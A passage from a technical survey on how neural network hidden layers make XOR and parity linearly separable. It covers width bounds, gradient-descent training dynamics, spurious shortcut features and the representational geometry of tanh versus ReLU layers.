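The first-layer threshold is the width at which a separate plane can cut each negative cell off from the positive class, as in the planet-and-satellites picture, rather than the width at which XOR becomes readable. It rose from 8 to 28 units and stayed between 6.9 and 8 times 1 + ω², close to the proportionality in the theorem. The selected widths are the pair with the smallest total at which the second layer also made XOR readable. The second-layer width in this pair rose from 12 to 256, much faster than 1 +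 ω², and Liu and Yang acknowledge that it did not grow linearly. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a sufficient width, but the experiment does not confirm the predicted rate for the second layer.

The second experiment held ω² at about 0.5 and raised the span dimension from 32 to 512. The selected widths stayed at 16 and 24 units. To keep ω² constant, Liu and Yang had to make the cells thinner as they added dimensions, by roughly a factor of four over the whole range. But cells of a fixed radius would have a larger Gaussian width in more dimensions and, going by the first experiment, would need wider layers.

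Nearly all of this width is needed only because the directions are chosen at random. The first two coordinates are constant within each cell. The two units max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − 2x₂) do not depend on the other 1,022 coordinates, and their sum is 2 on one class and 0 on the other, whatever the size or dimension of the cells.

In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of pairing into a general recipe for ReLU, GELU and SiLU. They look for an affine function g that is large, with either sign, on the target class and near zero on the points to be separated from it. ReLU(g) and ReLU(−g) add up to |g|, which separates the two groups. A third unit preserves any separation a line had already achieved. They measure progress by the smallest number of points from the other class that a half-space must include if it contains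 the whole target class. For XOR with the false corners as the target, this number is 1, and a layer of three units with g = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 reduces it to 0. For GELU and SiLU, g must also be multiplied by a large enough factor that the functions' dips below zero don't spoil the sum. For these corners, a factor above 0.48 for GELU or 0.79 for SiLU is sufficient. On one family of planar data, their recipe uses a single layer of three units, while an earlier construction used two ReLU layers with widths of 4 and 2.

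### Regions that extend forever

On unbounded regions, random layers can fail at any width. In an example by Liu and Yang, the classes are three horizontal strips that start at x₁ = 0 and continue to the right without end. The negative strip has x₂ between −½ and ½. The positive strips lie above and below it, with x₂ between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1. Two chosen ReLU units separate them easily, because

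max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₂) − ¾ = |x₂| − ¾

is at least ¼ on the positive strips and at most −¼ on the negative one.

Random ReLU layers with Gaussian weights never separate these strips, at any width or depth. A random unit almost surely has a nonzero weight on x₁. Far enough to the right, that term outweighs everything else, so each unit is on across all three strips or off across all three. The whole network is then affine there, and the earlier midpoint argument rules out a readout, because the negative point (t, 0) is halfway between the positive points (t, 1) and (t, −1). The chosen units separate the strips because their weight on x₁ is exactly zero. If the strips had finite length, a wide enough random layer would separate them.

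XOR has a natural unbounded version too, in which each corner becomes the part of its quadrant where |x₁| and |x₂| are both at least 1. Neighbouring regions are then separated by a gap of 2. The four-ReLU formula |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| still separates the classes, since it is at least 2 in the regions where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and at most −2 in the others.

A wide enough random layer without biases separates the quadrants, although Liu and Yang's random-layer theorem does not cover them. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The quadrants fail it because a point in the lower right quadrant can reach the upper right one with any horizontal shift, so the difference cone contains a complete horizontal line. An affine function can follow the single label change between these two quadrants, whereas the label changes twice across the strips. The readout must be zero along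 each half of both axes. This imposes four equations on its weights, and a wide layer has enough weights left over to get the signs right inside the quadrants.

With three inputs, one hidden layer is no longer enough. Let the regions be the parts of the eight octants where |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₃| are all at least 1, and let the class be the sign of x₁x₂x₃. Neighbouring regions are again 2 apart. Liu and Yang prove that no single hidden ReLU layer of finite width can separate the classes, even with chosen weights and biases.

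The proof uses the readout's total far from the origin, where the biases matter less and less and the total divided by the distance approaches the total of a bias-free network. Since ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2, this limit is the sum of a linear function and an even function. Opposite octants have opposite classes, so the linear part must either be zero or have the sign of x₁x₂x₃. No linear function has that sign in all eight octants, so the linear part is zero. The even part takes equal values at opposite points, where the classes require opposite signs, so it is zero too. The total therefore stops growing and settles to a constant along almost every direction.

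These constants can't give the right classes either. When a direction crosses the plane x₁ = 0 away from the boundaries of other units, only units that depend on x₁ alone change the constant, so the change is the same wherever the crossing happens. But parity requires the total to go up when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs.

Two-input XOR avoids the contradiction because it is an even function, so the even part of a ReLU layer can keep growing with the correct sign. One layer can't separate the four-input version. If it could, holding the fourth input at 1 would give a layer that separates the three-input version, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every larger number of inputs.

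Three ReLU units in one layer compute the parity on the eight corners alone, so the obstacle comes entirely from the unbounded regions. A second hidden layer removes it. The first layer can compute u = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| with four units and use two more, max(0, x₃) and max(0, −x₃), to pass x₃ on. The second layer then applies the four-ReLU formula to u and x₃. The result, |u + x₃| − |u − x₃|, has the sign of x₁x₂x₃ and an absolute value of at least 2 in every octant.

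## Training the hidden layer

Even if a network is wide enough for its hidden layer to make XOR linearly separable, training may not produce such a layer. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Whether it reaches a suitable layer depends on the starting weights, the activation function and the data.

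### Four corners and the luck of the start

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, studied a network simple enough to follow by hand. It has 2k ReLU units without biases and takes ±1 inputs. The readout adds the outputs of k positive units and subtracts the outputs of k negative units. Only the hidden weights change during training. With y = +1 where XOR is true and −1 where it is false, and f(x) for the readout's total, the loss at each corner is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so a corner stops influencing the weights once its total has the right sign and a size of at least 1. (Brutzkus and Globerson label the corners the other way round, which only swaps the two groups of units.)

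The smallest k that can compute XOR is 2. That network is the four-ReLU map again, with one unit for each corner.

If a positive unit with weights w is on at the true corner (1, −1) when training starts, it is off at the other true corner, (−1, 1). Each step in which (1, −1) still has a loss adds η(1, −1) to w, where η is the learning rate. The false corners lie on the perpendicular diagonal, so updates from them do not change w·(1, −1). The corner (−1, 1) does not change it either, because a ReLU unit has a gradient of zero while it is off. So w·(1, −1) never decreases, and the unit never turns on at (−1, 1). If all the positive units start on at the same true corner, the total at the other true corner can never become positive, and the network gets that corner wrong however long it trains.

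If each corner has a unit of the right sign, training brings every loss to zero in finitely many steps. While the loss at a corner is nonzero, the output of each such unit there grows by 2η per step. The output of each unit of the opposite sign at that corner never exceeds 2η or its starting value, whichever is larger, so the growing outputs eventually outweigh it.

Success therefore depends only on the initial weights. A random positive unit is equally likely to be on at either true corner, so all k of them choose the same one with probability 2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(1−k). The same holds independently for the negative units and the false corners, so the chance that the initial weights cover all four corners is

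(1 − 2^(1−k))².

| k | Hidden units | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 56% |
| 4 | 8 | 77% |
| 6 | 12 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.6% |

The first row agrees with Brutzkus and Globerson's theorem that gradient descent fails with probability at least 0.75 when k = 2. For k above 16, they prove that it succeeds with probability at least about 0.997 and that the weight vectors cluster around the two diagonals. Their proof requires close to half of each group to be on at every corner the group serves. This is a stronger condition than coverage, so the formula predicts reliable training at smaller widths than the theorem guarantees.

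Four hidden units can represent XOR, but this method needs about twenty to find a solution reliably. The difficulty comes from fixing the readout's signs in advance, which prevents a unit from switching between raising and lowering the output. Four random bias-free ReLU units make XOR linearly separable 98.4% of the time, so freezing the hidden layer and training the readout would usually succeed where this network usually fails.

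In a larger version of the problem, the same shortage causes test errors instead of training errors. Each input is a string of ±1 pairs, and the label is positive if any pair has two equal values. The network applies the same units to every pair and keeps each unit's largest output. If the positive training examples usually contain both positive patterns, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a small network can fit the training set after finding only one of them. It then fails on test inputs that contain only the other. In Brutzkus and Globerson's experiments, wider networks had lower test error even among runs with no training error.

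### Local minima

A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. The failed ReLU runs end in one, but runs with other activation functions need not. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) credits Hamey with showing in 1998 that the XOR task has no local minima for feedforward networks, which mostly used sigmoid units at the time. The ReLU example shows that this result does not hold for every activation function. A sigmoid's derivative is never exactly zero, so every corner always influences every unit at least slightly, although training can still be slow where the loss is nearly flat.

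Small sigmoid networks learn XOR in practice. In *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026) placed 100 points around each corner of the unit square, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A network with one sigmoid hidden layer classified every test point correctly after thousands of passes through the data, while logistic regression, a linear method, failed.

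A ReLU network of minimal width can also be free of traps. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and Li (2026) trained a two-unit network to imitate another two-unit network on Gaussian inputs. They prove that if both units have nonzero weights, every point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum or a saddle. A saddle has at least one downhill direction, so training can leave it. The two units first move towards the same direction, halfway between the two targets, and then separate. One likely reason for the difference from XOR is that Gaussian inputs lie in every direction, so even a slight rotation changes the set of inputs for which a unit is on. With XOR's four corners, that set changes only when the unit's boundary crosses a corner.

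### Two relevant inputs among many

XOR on two inputs has only four possible cases, which leaves nothing to generalise to. The problem becomes harder when the label is the XOR of two inputs among d. Suppose all d inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂. The learner must identify the two relevant inputs from examples alone, out of d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs.

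A kernel method with a fixed kernel K predicts with a weighted sum of n functions K(xᵢ, ·), one for each training example. Its predictions therefore lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The products xᵢxⱼ for different pairs are orthogonal functions of equal length, so an n-dimensional space can contain, in total, only as much of them as n whole products. If the kernel treats all inputs alike, every pair gets the same expected share, which is at most

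2n/(d(d − 1)).

With 100 inputs and 500 examples, a kernel method can account for no more than about 10% of the label's variance on average. To account for most of the variance, it needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to the square of the number of inputs. The same limits apply to the width of an untrained hidden layer, because p random units span at most p dimensions.

This argument concerns the fitted values, not just their signs. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) cites proofs that the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn XOR.

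A trained hidden layer avoids this limit because its features depend on the labels. Glasgow proves that a ReLU network needs only d examples, up to a factor of a power of log d, when trained with standard minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a fresh batch of examples. Earlier proofs of the same rate relied on unusual architectures, impractically long training procedures, or an algorithm that was given the coordinate system. The rate is close to the best possible for any method that works equally well after the input space is rotated.

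### What the activation function does to the first step

The initial weights are small, so the network's total starts near zero, where the logistic loss that Glasgow uses pulls every example towards its label with the same strength. On average over the data, one step changes the weights w of a hidden unit with readout weight a and bias b by

ηa·E[y σ′(w·x + b) x].

For an odd activation function without a bias, the expected initial gradient of the hidden weights is exactly zero. The derivative of an odd function is even, so replacing x with −x leaves y and σ′(w·x) unchanged but flips the sign of the factor x, and the contributions of opposite inputs cancel. The expected gradient of the readout weights is also zero. Further training does not help, because such a network cannot compute XOR with any weights. With a convex loss such as the logistic, the best it can do is output zero at every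 input.

For the square, σ′(z) = 2z. Since yx₁ = −x₂ and yx₂ = −x₁, the expected step changes w₁ by −2ηaw₂ and w₂ by −2ηaw₁, and leaves all the other weights alone. Adding and subtracting the two changes shows that

- w₁ − w₂ is multiplied by 1 + 2ηa,
- w₁ + w₂ is multiplied by 1 − 2ηa.

The unit turns towards the diagonal on which XOR is true if a is positive, and towards the other diagonal if a is negative. The four-unit construction requires units of both kinds.

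When w₁ and w₂ are small, the 2 becomes κ for other activation functions, where κ is the average of σ″(w·x + b) over the inputs. This is the same curvature that determined a unit's contrast earlier. ReLU has all its curvature at the kink, so its κ is the probability density of w·x at that point. With many inputs, w·x is roughly normal with standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w, so the density at zero is about 0.40/‖w‖.

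| Activation function | κ for many inputs |
|---|---|
| Square | 2 |
| ReLU, b = 0 | 0.40/‖w‖ |
| GELU, b = 0, small ‖w‖ | 0.80 |
| SiLU, b = 0, small ‖w‖ | 0.50 |
| tanh, b = 0 | 0 |
| tanh, b = 1, small ‖w‖ | −0.64 |

Because the value for tanh is negative, the unit turns towards the other diagonal, where its downward curvature is useful. Learning depends on the size of aκ. If the readout weight is as large as ‖w‖, a ReLU unit grows by a factor of 1 + 0.40η per step, however small the initial weights are. A smooth unit's growth rate is proportional to a, so shrinking all the weights of a smooth network delays learning.

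### Finding the signal, then amplifying it

Glasgow's proof divides the ReLU network's training into two phases. The signal is the part of the weight vector w along the diagonal that matches the sign of a, and the opposing part is the part along the other diagonal. The remaining d − 2 weights are noise. If w is random, the signal makes up about 1/√d of its length.

In the signal-finding phase, the total is still so small that the units barely affect one another. Each step multiplies the signal by about 1 + 0.40η and the opposing part by about 1 − 0.40η, while the noise hardly changes. The signal therefore needs about ln(√d)/(0.40η) steps to become as large as the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, this takes about 115 steps, and squaring d would double that number.

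The method needs about d examples because of its batch size. In a batch of m examples, the random error in each weight's gradient is about 0.7|a|/√m, while the gradient that drives the signal starts at about 0.4|a|/√d. The error is smaller than the signal only if m is several times d. The number of steps grows only logarithmically, so the total number of examples stays close to d.

By the end of the phase, the signal for each of the four corners dominates in at least a tenth of the units. The network can work without the remaining units, which may have started with too little signal, but a network with only four units would need all four.

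In the signal-heavy phase, the total is large enough that the loss differs noticeably between corners. A corner with a small total still has a large loss, so the units that contribute to its total grow fastest, and the totals at the four corners even out. The readout weights now matter too. A larger signal increases the unit's readout weight, which speeds up the signal's growth, so units with a strong signal outgrow the others. If the readout weights had fixed, equal sizes, units with strong and weak signals might grow at comparable rates, and Glasgow's proof would no longer work. This phase takes on the order of log log d/η steps, far fewer than the first phase.

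The theorem holds for sufficiently large d and requires a new batch of at least about d examples at every step. Glasgow leaves open the case of one example per step. Full-batch training on a fixed dataset would also need a different argument, because the usual one requires about d² examples to make all the gradients accurate at once.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a threshold for n/d above which a class of two-layer networks learns the relevant directions. The formula shows how the threshold depends on the activation function, width and initial weights. According to the paper, training first follows large gradients and then directions in which the loss curves downwards. Learning XOR depends on the second stage, because the expected gradient is almost zero for a unit with almost no signal.

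### Quadratic units and doubling

With a quadratic activation, the signal grows in an especially simple way. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024) use m quadratic units with fixed readout signs, half positive and half negative. Their loss is linear, −y·f(x), so an example's influence does not depend on how well the network classifies it. They set the learning rate to m, far larger than most theory allows.

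With these choices, each step multiplies w by the identity matrix plus or minus the batch average of y·xxᵀ. In expectation, this doubles the component of w along one diagonal and removes the component along the other. Training is thus a form of power iteration, the standard way of finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication. The signal starts at about 1/√d and reaches about √d after log₂ d doublings. The random error in the batch average is of order √(d/n), so a batch of n examples is again useful only when n is larger than d.

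Taheri and colleagues prove that test accuracy approaches 100% after log d steps. The table compares this with the other results, omitting logarithmic factors in the number of examples.

| Method | Width | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | polynomial in d | d² | d² |
| ReLU, both layers trained | a power of log d | a power of log d | d |
| Square, hidden layer trained | constant | log d | d |

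With a constant width, the risk of failure does not vanish as d grows. The theorem allows a failure probability of e^(−m/16), which is 29% for the 20 units in the experiments. A network needs 48 units to bring this below 5%.

The theorem also requires batches of d·log¹⁴(d) examples, a logarithmic factor so large that the total number of examples falls below d² only when d exceeds about 10²⁷. The experiments are a better guide to how many examples are needed in practice. With batches of only three to six times d, a network with 20 quadratic units reached almost perfect accuracy, and the number of steps grew logarithmically with d.

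### Trading width for examples

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask whether extra width can replace some of the examples. They replace the training algorithm with an idealised learner that sees every gradient with a limited error. They measure width by the number of different directions the units' outputs span to a given accuracy, so duplicate units do not count. For the parity of k relevant inputs among D, they derive the trade-off

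examples × effective width ≈ D^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors. For XOR, k = 2 and the right-hand side is D. The quadratic network sits at one end of this trade-off, with constant width and about D examples.

At the other extreme, the hidden layer has about D units, each depending on a single input. If a unit's derivative σ′ depends on xⱼ, the gradient for its weight on xᵢ contains the average of y·xᵢ·xⱼ, which is zero unless i and j are the two relevant inputs. One rough measurement of all the gradients is therefore enough to identify the pair. The lower limit of about d examples for rotation-invariant methods does not apply here, because units that depend on a single input favor the coordinate axes.

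The evidence for two-input parity is limited. Singh and colleagues' most general lower bound grows like D^(k−2), which is constant when k = 2. Their sharper bound does not account for the signs of the hidden weights, so applying it to ordinary training relies on their conjecture that networks do not use those signs. They also assume that information from successive examples adds up as it would if the weights were fixed. Their experiments cover only k = 3, with 5 to 11 inputs, where the measured width summed over training grew roughly as predicted.

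### Inputs close to the boundary

The binary inputs used so far leave a gap between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) removes this gap by drawing all d coordinates of each point from a standard normal distribution and labelling the point by the sign of −x₁x₂. About 15% of the points then lie within 0.1 of a class boundary, and points can lie arbitrarily close to one.

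The first phase still works, but the signal grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step instead of 1 + 0.40η, because inputs near the boundary provide little information about which diagonal to follow. Individual units grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi track four blocks of units instead, one for each direction along the two diagonals. They prove that the blocks stay nearly equal in total size, which is necessary for the boundary to be correct.

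Once the blocks dominate, the network's total is close to a multiple of |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, whose absolute value is twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. Inputs near an axis therefore have totals near zero even when the network classifies them correctly. With blocks of size N, the average loss falls only in proportion to 1/N, whereas on the binary corners it falls exponentially in N.

The theorem still requires only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, but its bound on the loss is of order 1/√(log log d). Ignoring a constant factor, the bound falls only from 0.62 for a million inputs to 0.55 for a trillion. The classification result is more useful. For large d, the network correctly classifies any point at a fixed distance from both axes with high probability. In a simulation with 600 inputs and 400 units, it made mistakes only in a thin strip around the axes.

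Braun and Imaizumi also varied the data. Training still succeeded with other input distributions that were symmetric about the two diagonals. When the inputs had unequal variances, the network still learned the boundary, but its weights changed in a less orderly way. Flipping 5% of the training labels noticeably reduced test performance, although the learned boundary moved only slightly.

### Noisy clusters and flipped labels

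Flipped labels do less harm in the setting that Meng and colleagues study. Each input has two parts in random order. One is an XOR corner, embedded in d dimensions at distance ‖μ‖ from the origin, and the other is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₚ in each coordinate. A small fraction p of the labels is flipped. A ReLU network with fixed readout signs applies the same hidden units to both parts and trains until it fits every label, including the flipped ones.

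Such a network can still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In very high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The network can therefore memorise a wrong label through that example's own noise, with little effect on new inputs. Meng and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σₚ⁴d:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ is larger by a sufficient constant factor, the test error is close to p, the lowest possible.
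- If it is smaller by a sufficient constant factor, the test error exceeds p by at least a fixed amount.

With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the two sides are equal when ‖μ‖ is about 3.2σₚ. The noise is about 100σₚ long so, ignoring the unknown constants, the network can learn XOR from a signal about thirty times shorter than the noise.

Meng and colleagues informally suggest that when ‖μ‖ and σₚ are similar, their theorem needs only slightly more than d examples, while kernels need more than d². However, the theorem requires d to be at least of order n², which rules out having more examples than dimensions. It applies when the signal is strong and examples are few, so it cannot settle the comparison with kernels.

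If the XOR square becomes a rectangle, its diagonals are no longer perpendicular, so examples from one class also change a unit's component along the other class's diagonal. The theorem covers rectangles whose long side is less than √3 times the short one. For longer rectangles, Meng and colleagues prove a weaker result that leaves a gap between the conditions for success and failure. In simulations with sides in the ratio 3 to 1 and 10% of labels flipped, the boundary between high and low accuracy still followed the ratio of n‖μ‖⁴ to σₚ⁴d.

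### Shortcuts

A training set may also contain an easier way to predict the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, start from Glasgow's network and data but make a third input, x₃, equal to the label with probability 1 − λ. If λ is 0.05, a network that outputs x₃ is right 95% of the time on this data, but only half the time on data where x₃ is unrelated to the label.

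The first gradient step already changes the weights more towards the shortcut than towards XOR. A ReLU unit is active for about half of the examples, so the expected change in its weight on x₃ is about ηa(½ − λ), regardless of the weight's current value. The change in the XOR signal is proportional to the signal itself, which starts at about 1/√d of the weight vector's length. With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.05, the change towards the shortcut is more than a hundred times larger than the change towards XOR.

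Very soon, the weight on x₃ has the same sign as the readout weight in every unit. It then grows exponentially, and after about log log d/η steps the network's answer is almost always x₃. XOR would take much longer to emerge on its own, about log d/η steps.

The shortcut then slows the learning of XOR in two ways. First, the network already classifies most examples correctly by a large margin, so their loss gradients are tiny. Second, the large weight on x₃ largely determines whether a unit is on or off, so reversing x₁ and x₂ rarely switches the unit. The XOR signal grows only through inputs where this reversal does switch it.

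LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the shortcut still dominates when XOR would otherwise have been learned. Accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where x₃ agrees with the label and 0% on inputs where it doesn't. Larger batches don't prevent this. For very small initial weights, the theorem uses batches far larger than XOR alone would need, and the outcome is the same.

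The network learns XOR sooner when the shortcut is less reliable. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the typical total reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), the log-odds that x₃ is right. At that point, the examples that contradict the shortcut balance those that support it, and both groups still have enough loss to make the XOR signal grow. For a simplified model with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long XOR then takes to overtake the shortcut. If the signal starts at 0.01, their formula gives about 13/η steps for λ = 0.1, 59/η for λ = 0.01 and 404/η for λ = 0.001.

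They have no proof for the full network in this case, but their simulations with 100 inputs show the same pattern. When λ was large enough, networks with 50 units eventually classified both groups of inputs correctly. In networks with 10 units, several units learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, so the hidden layer contained two sets of features.

A common fix for reliance on a shortcut is to keep the hidden layer and retrain only the readout on balanced data. This assumes that the hidden layer has learned the right feature but the readout gives it too little weight, which is true in the simulations with a weaker shortcut. With an extreme shortcut, the XOR signal in the hidden layer barely grows from its random starting value, so a retrained readout gets little more of that signal than it would from an untrained layer.

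## What tanh and ReLU networks retain after training

A hidden layer that makes one labelling readable may keep or lose everything else about its inputs, as the folding and merging maps showed. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) found that trained tanh layers mostly take on the structure of the labels, while trained ReLU layers keep more of the structure of the inputs.

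### Four clusters between a square and a tetrahedron

The inputs form four noisy clusters, two in each class, and a parameter δ sets the positions of their centres. At δ = 0, the centres are the corners of a square with each class on its own diagonal, as in XOR. At δ = 1, all four centres are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The map (x₁, x₂, c·x₁x₂) illustrates this range, with the flat square at c = 0 and the tetrahedron at c = 1.

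For any c above 0, the third coordinate alone separates the centres, so the task requires a hidden layer only at δ = 0. The other settings show what training does to a hidden layer that the task does not need.

Alleman and colleagues trained 20 networks per setting, each with one hidden layer. They froze the readout weights at +1 or −1 and trained only the input weights. In control runs with trainable readout weights, the geometry developed in much the same way.

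### Measuring the geometry

Decoding accuracy shows which labelings a linear readout can recover. Four clusters can be split into two pairs in three ways, so training on one labeling leaves two untrained. If the network is trained on XOR, the untrained labelings are x₁ and x₂. A linear readout can recover all three when the clusters form a tetrahedron. If each trained class merges into one point, any readout gets exactly half of the clusters right on an untrained labeling.

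Kernel alignment compares two representations of the same inputs. For each representation, subtract the mean and collect the inner products between all pairs of inputs in a matrix K. The alignment of K₁ and K₂ is

Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals 1 when the matrices are proportional. Target alignment compares the hidden layer with the labels, and input alignment compares it with the inputs. With labels of ±1, the target matrix has +1 for pairs in the same class and −1 for the others. The square has an alignment of 0 with this matrix, and the tetrahedron has 1/√3, or about 0.58.

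The parallelism score measures whether changing the label moves the representation in the same direction for each value of another variable. On the XOR square, changing the label from false to true moves the point by (0, −2) when x₁ = 1 and by (0, 2) when x₁ = −1. The score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is −1. On the tetrahedron, the vectors are (0, −2, −2) and (0, 2, −2), and the score is 0.

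Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a readout trained to predict the label under one condition and tested under the other. A readout trained on the two corners of the square where x₁ = 1 learns that XOR is true when x₂ is negative. This rule is wrong at both corners where x₁ = −1.

| Arrangement of the centres | Untrained labelings | Target alignment | Parallelism | Cross-condition accuracy |
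|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, classes on diagonals | both readable | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| Tetrahedron | both readable | 0.58 | 0 | 50% |
| One point per class | neither readable | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Neuroscientists call a representation abstract when its parallelism score is close to 1. A representation can achieve this without merging. For example, a square with the label along one axis and x₁ along the other has a score of 1 for both variables. But when two variables both have a score of 1, a linear readout cannot compute their XOR.

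### What training kept

At δ = 1, the labeling used for training became easy to decode in both tanh and ReLU networks. Labelings not used for training were also decodable in both, but training raised their decoding accuracy in ReLU networks and lowered it in tanh networks. After training, tanh layers had higher target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition accuracy than ReLU layers, but lower input alignment.

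At δ = 0, all three label-related measures stayed low for both activation functions. Alleman and colleagues note that a single layer cannot produce the label's geometry here, and this can be shown for any monotone activation function. Changing the label from false to true lowers x₂ when x₁ = 1 and raises it when x₁ = −1, so the output of a unit with a positive weight on x₂ cannot rise in both cases or fall in both. A negative weight only swaps the directions. No unit can therefore add a positive amount to the dot product of the two change vectors, and the parallelism score can't exceed 0, which is the four-ReLU map's score.

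Similar scores at δ = 0 therefore say little about whether XOR is readable, which for tanh also requires biases.

Between the extremes, tanh layers largely discarded the input structure in favour of the label once δ passed a small threshold, while ReLU layers aligned with the label gradually as δ increased. The ReLU layers kept clear traces of the input structure at every setting.

### How the derivative makes ReLU units specialize

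The explanation lies in the gradient step described earlier, written out for four clusters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the centres of the clusters with label 1, and n₁ and n₂ those with label 0. For a unit with a readout weight of +1, the step changes the weights w in proportion to

e · [σ′(w·p₁)p₁ + σ′(w·p₂)p₂ − σ′(w·n₁)n₁ − σ′(w·n₂)n₂].

Here e is the size of the network's error, which Alleman and colleagues assume is the same for every cluster. The value of σ′ at each cluster scales that cluster's contribution to the change in w. If σ′ were equal at all four clusters, w would move along p₁ + p₂ − n₁ − n₂, which is the interaction contrast of the centres up to sign. Alleman and colleagues call this the inter-class axis, and they call p₁ − p₂ and n₁ − n₂ the intra-class axes.

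At δ = 1, their first experiment used random centres. Such centres are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so moving w towards p₁ hardly changes w·p₂. Each weighted input then grows or shrinks separately, at a rate set by σ′ at its current value.

Suppose w·p₁ starts at 1 and w·p₂ at −1, and training lasts long enough to add 10 to a weighted input whose σ′ is always 1. In a ReLU unit, σ′ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the weighted inputs become 11 and −1, and the unit outputs 11 at p₁ and 0 at p₂. In a tanh unit, σ′ is never zero but shrinks as the weighted input moves away from zero. The larger weighted input therefore grows more and more slowly, and the smaller one nearly reaches it, giving about 2.21 and 2.05. The outputs are 0.98 and 0.97, so the unit barely distinguishes the two clusters.

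ReLU units specialize because they output zero when their weighted input is negative. About half of bias-free units with random weights are initially active at exactly one of p₁ and p₂, and training strengthens this selectivity. A layer with such units keeps clusters of the same class apart, so labelings the network wasn't trained on can still be read from the layer.

The update also explains why tanh layers change abruptly with δ. In the picture with height c, a tanh unit with small weights has σ′ close to 1 at all four centres, so the pulls along the square's two diagonals cancel and only the contrast remains, however small c is. A ReLU unit that is active at one cluster of each class instead moves along p₁ − n₁. The contrast makes up a fraction c²/(1 + c²) of that vector's squared length, which is 50% at c = 1, 20% at c = 0.5 and 4% at c = 0.2.

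### Noise and two-sided saturation

Alleman and colleagues also varied the noise in the training inputs but measured every trained network at the same noise level. As the training noise increased, tanh layers switched sharply from a geometry that reflected the label to one that preserved the inputs, much like a ReLU layer's. The switch came at higher noise when δ was larger. Noise hides the small component of the inputs that correlates with the label, so a tanh network with too little separation behaves as it does near δ = 0.

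ReLU layers changed much less, and moderate noise made them slightly more aligned with the label. Without noise, a unit that started with a strong enough preference within a class kept it. With noise, some of these units turned towards the inter-class axis. Very high noise lowered the alignment again, and Alleman and colleagues don't explain why.

Unlike ReLU, tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off on both sides. To separate these effects, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU at 1, giving min(max(z, 0), 1). Networks with this function behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU's kink so that the function was linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off on both sides therefore matters more than the function's shape near zero.

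The noiseless calculation above can't fully account for the clipped function, because a clipped unit that is off at p₂ would stay off there too. Noise probably explains the rest. Some samples from the second cluster cross the threshold and contribute to the unit's gradient, while the first cluster stops contributing once the unit's output for that cluster reaches the ceiling. An ordinary ReLU unit has no ceiling, so the first cluster keeps contributing.

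### More clusters, more layers and images

When the network is trained on two labels instead of one, the four clusters have the labels (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The only other way to split the clusters into two pairs is by the XOR of the labels, which the network isn't trained to output. Tanh layers again followed the geometry of the targets more closely than ReLU layers did. In ReLU layers, roughly half of the units responded mainly to a single cluster after training. Such a unit computes an AND of the two labels or their negations, so its average response differs between the two values of their XOR. A network can therefore learn features that help to read out XOR even when its task doesn't require XOR.

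Alleman and colleagues then used 8 or 32 clusters with random binary labels, and varied both the number of labels and the alignment between inputs and targets. Target alignment always rose more steeply in tanh networks. The other measures were less consistent:

- Parallelism rose when there were few labels but fell when there were many, because the targets themselves then have low parallelism.
- In several cases with few labels, a large difference in parallelism came with little difference in cross-condition accuracy, possibly because the decoding task was easy for both.

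Networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers learned five labels of 32 clusters that no linear readout of the inputs could separate. Each label depended on a nonlinear combination of two input dimensions in the easier task, as in XOR, and of all five in the harder task, as in parity. Target alignment rose and input alignment fell from layer to layer. The last layer was more aligned with the targets in tanh networks than in ReLU networks, especially on the harder task. Extra layers thus remove the limit that made tanh and ReLU look alike at δ = 0.

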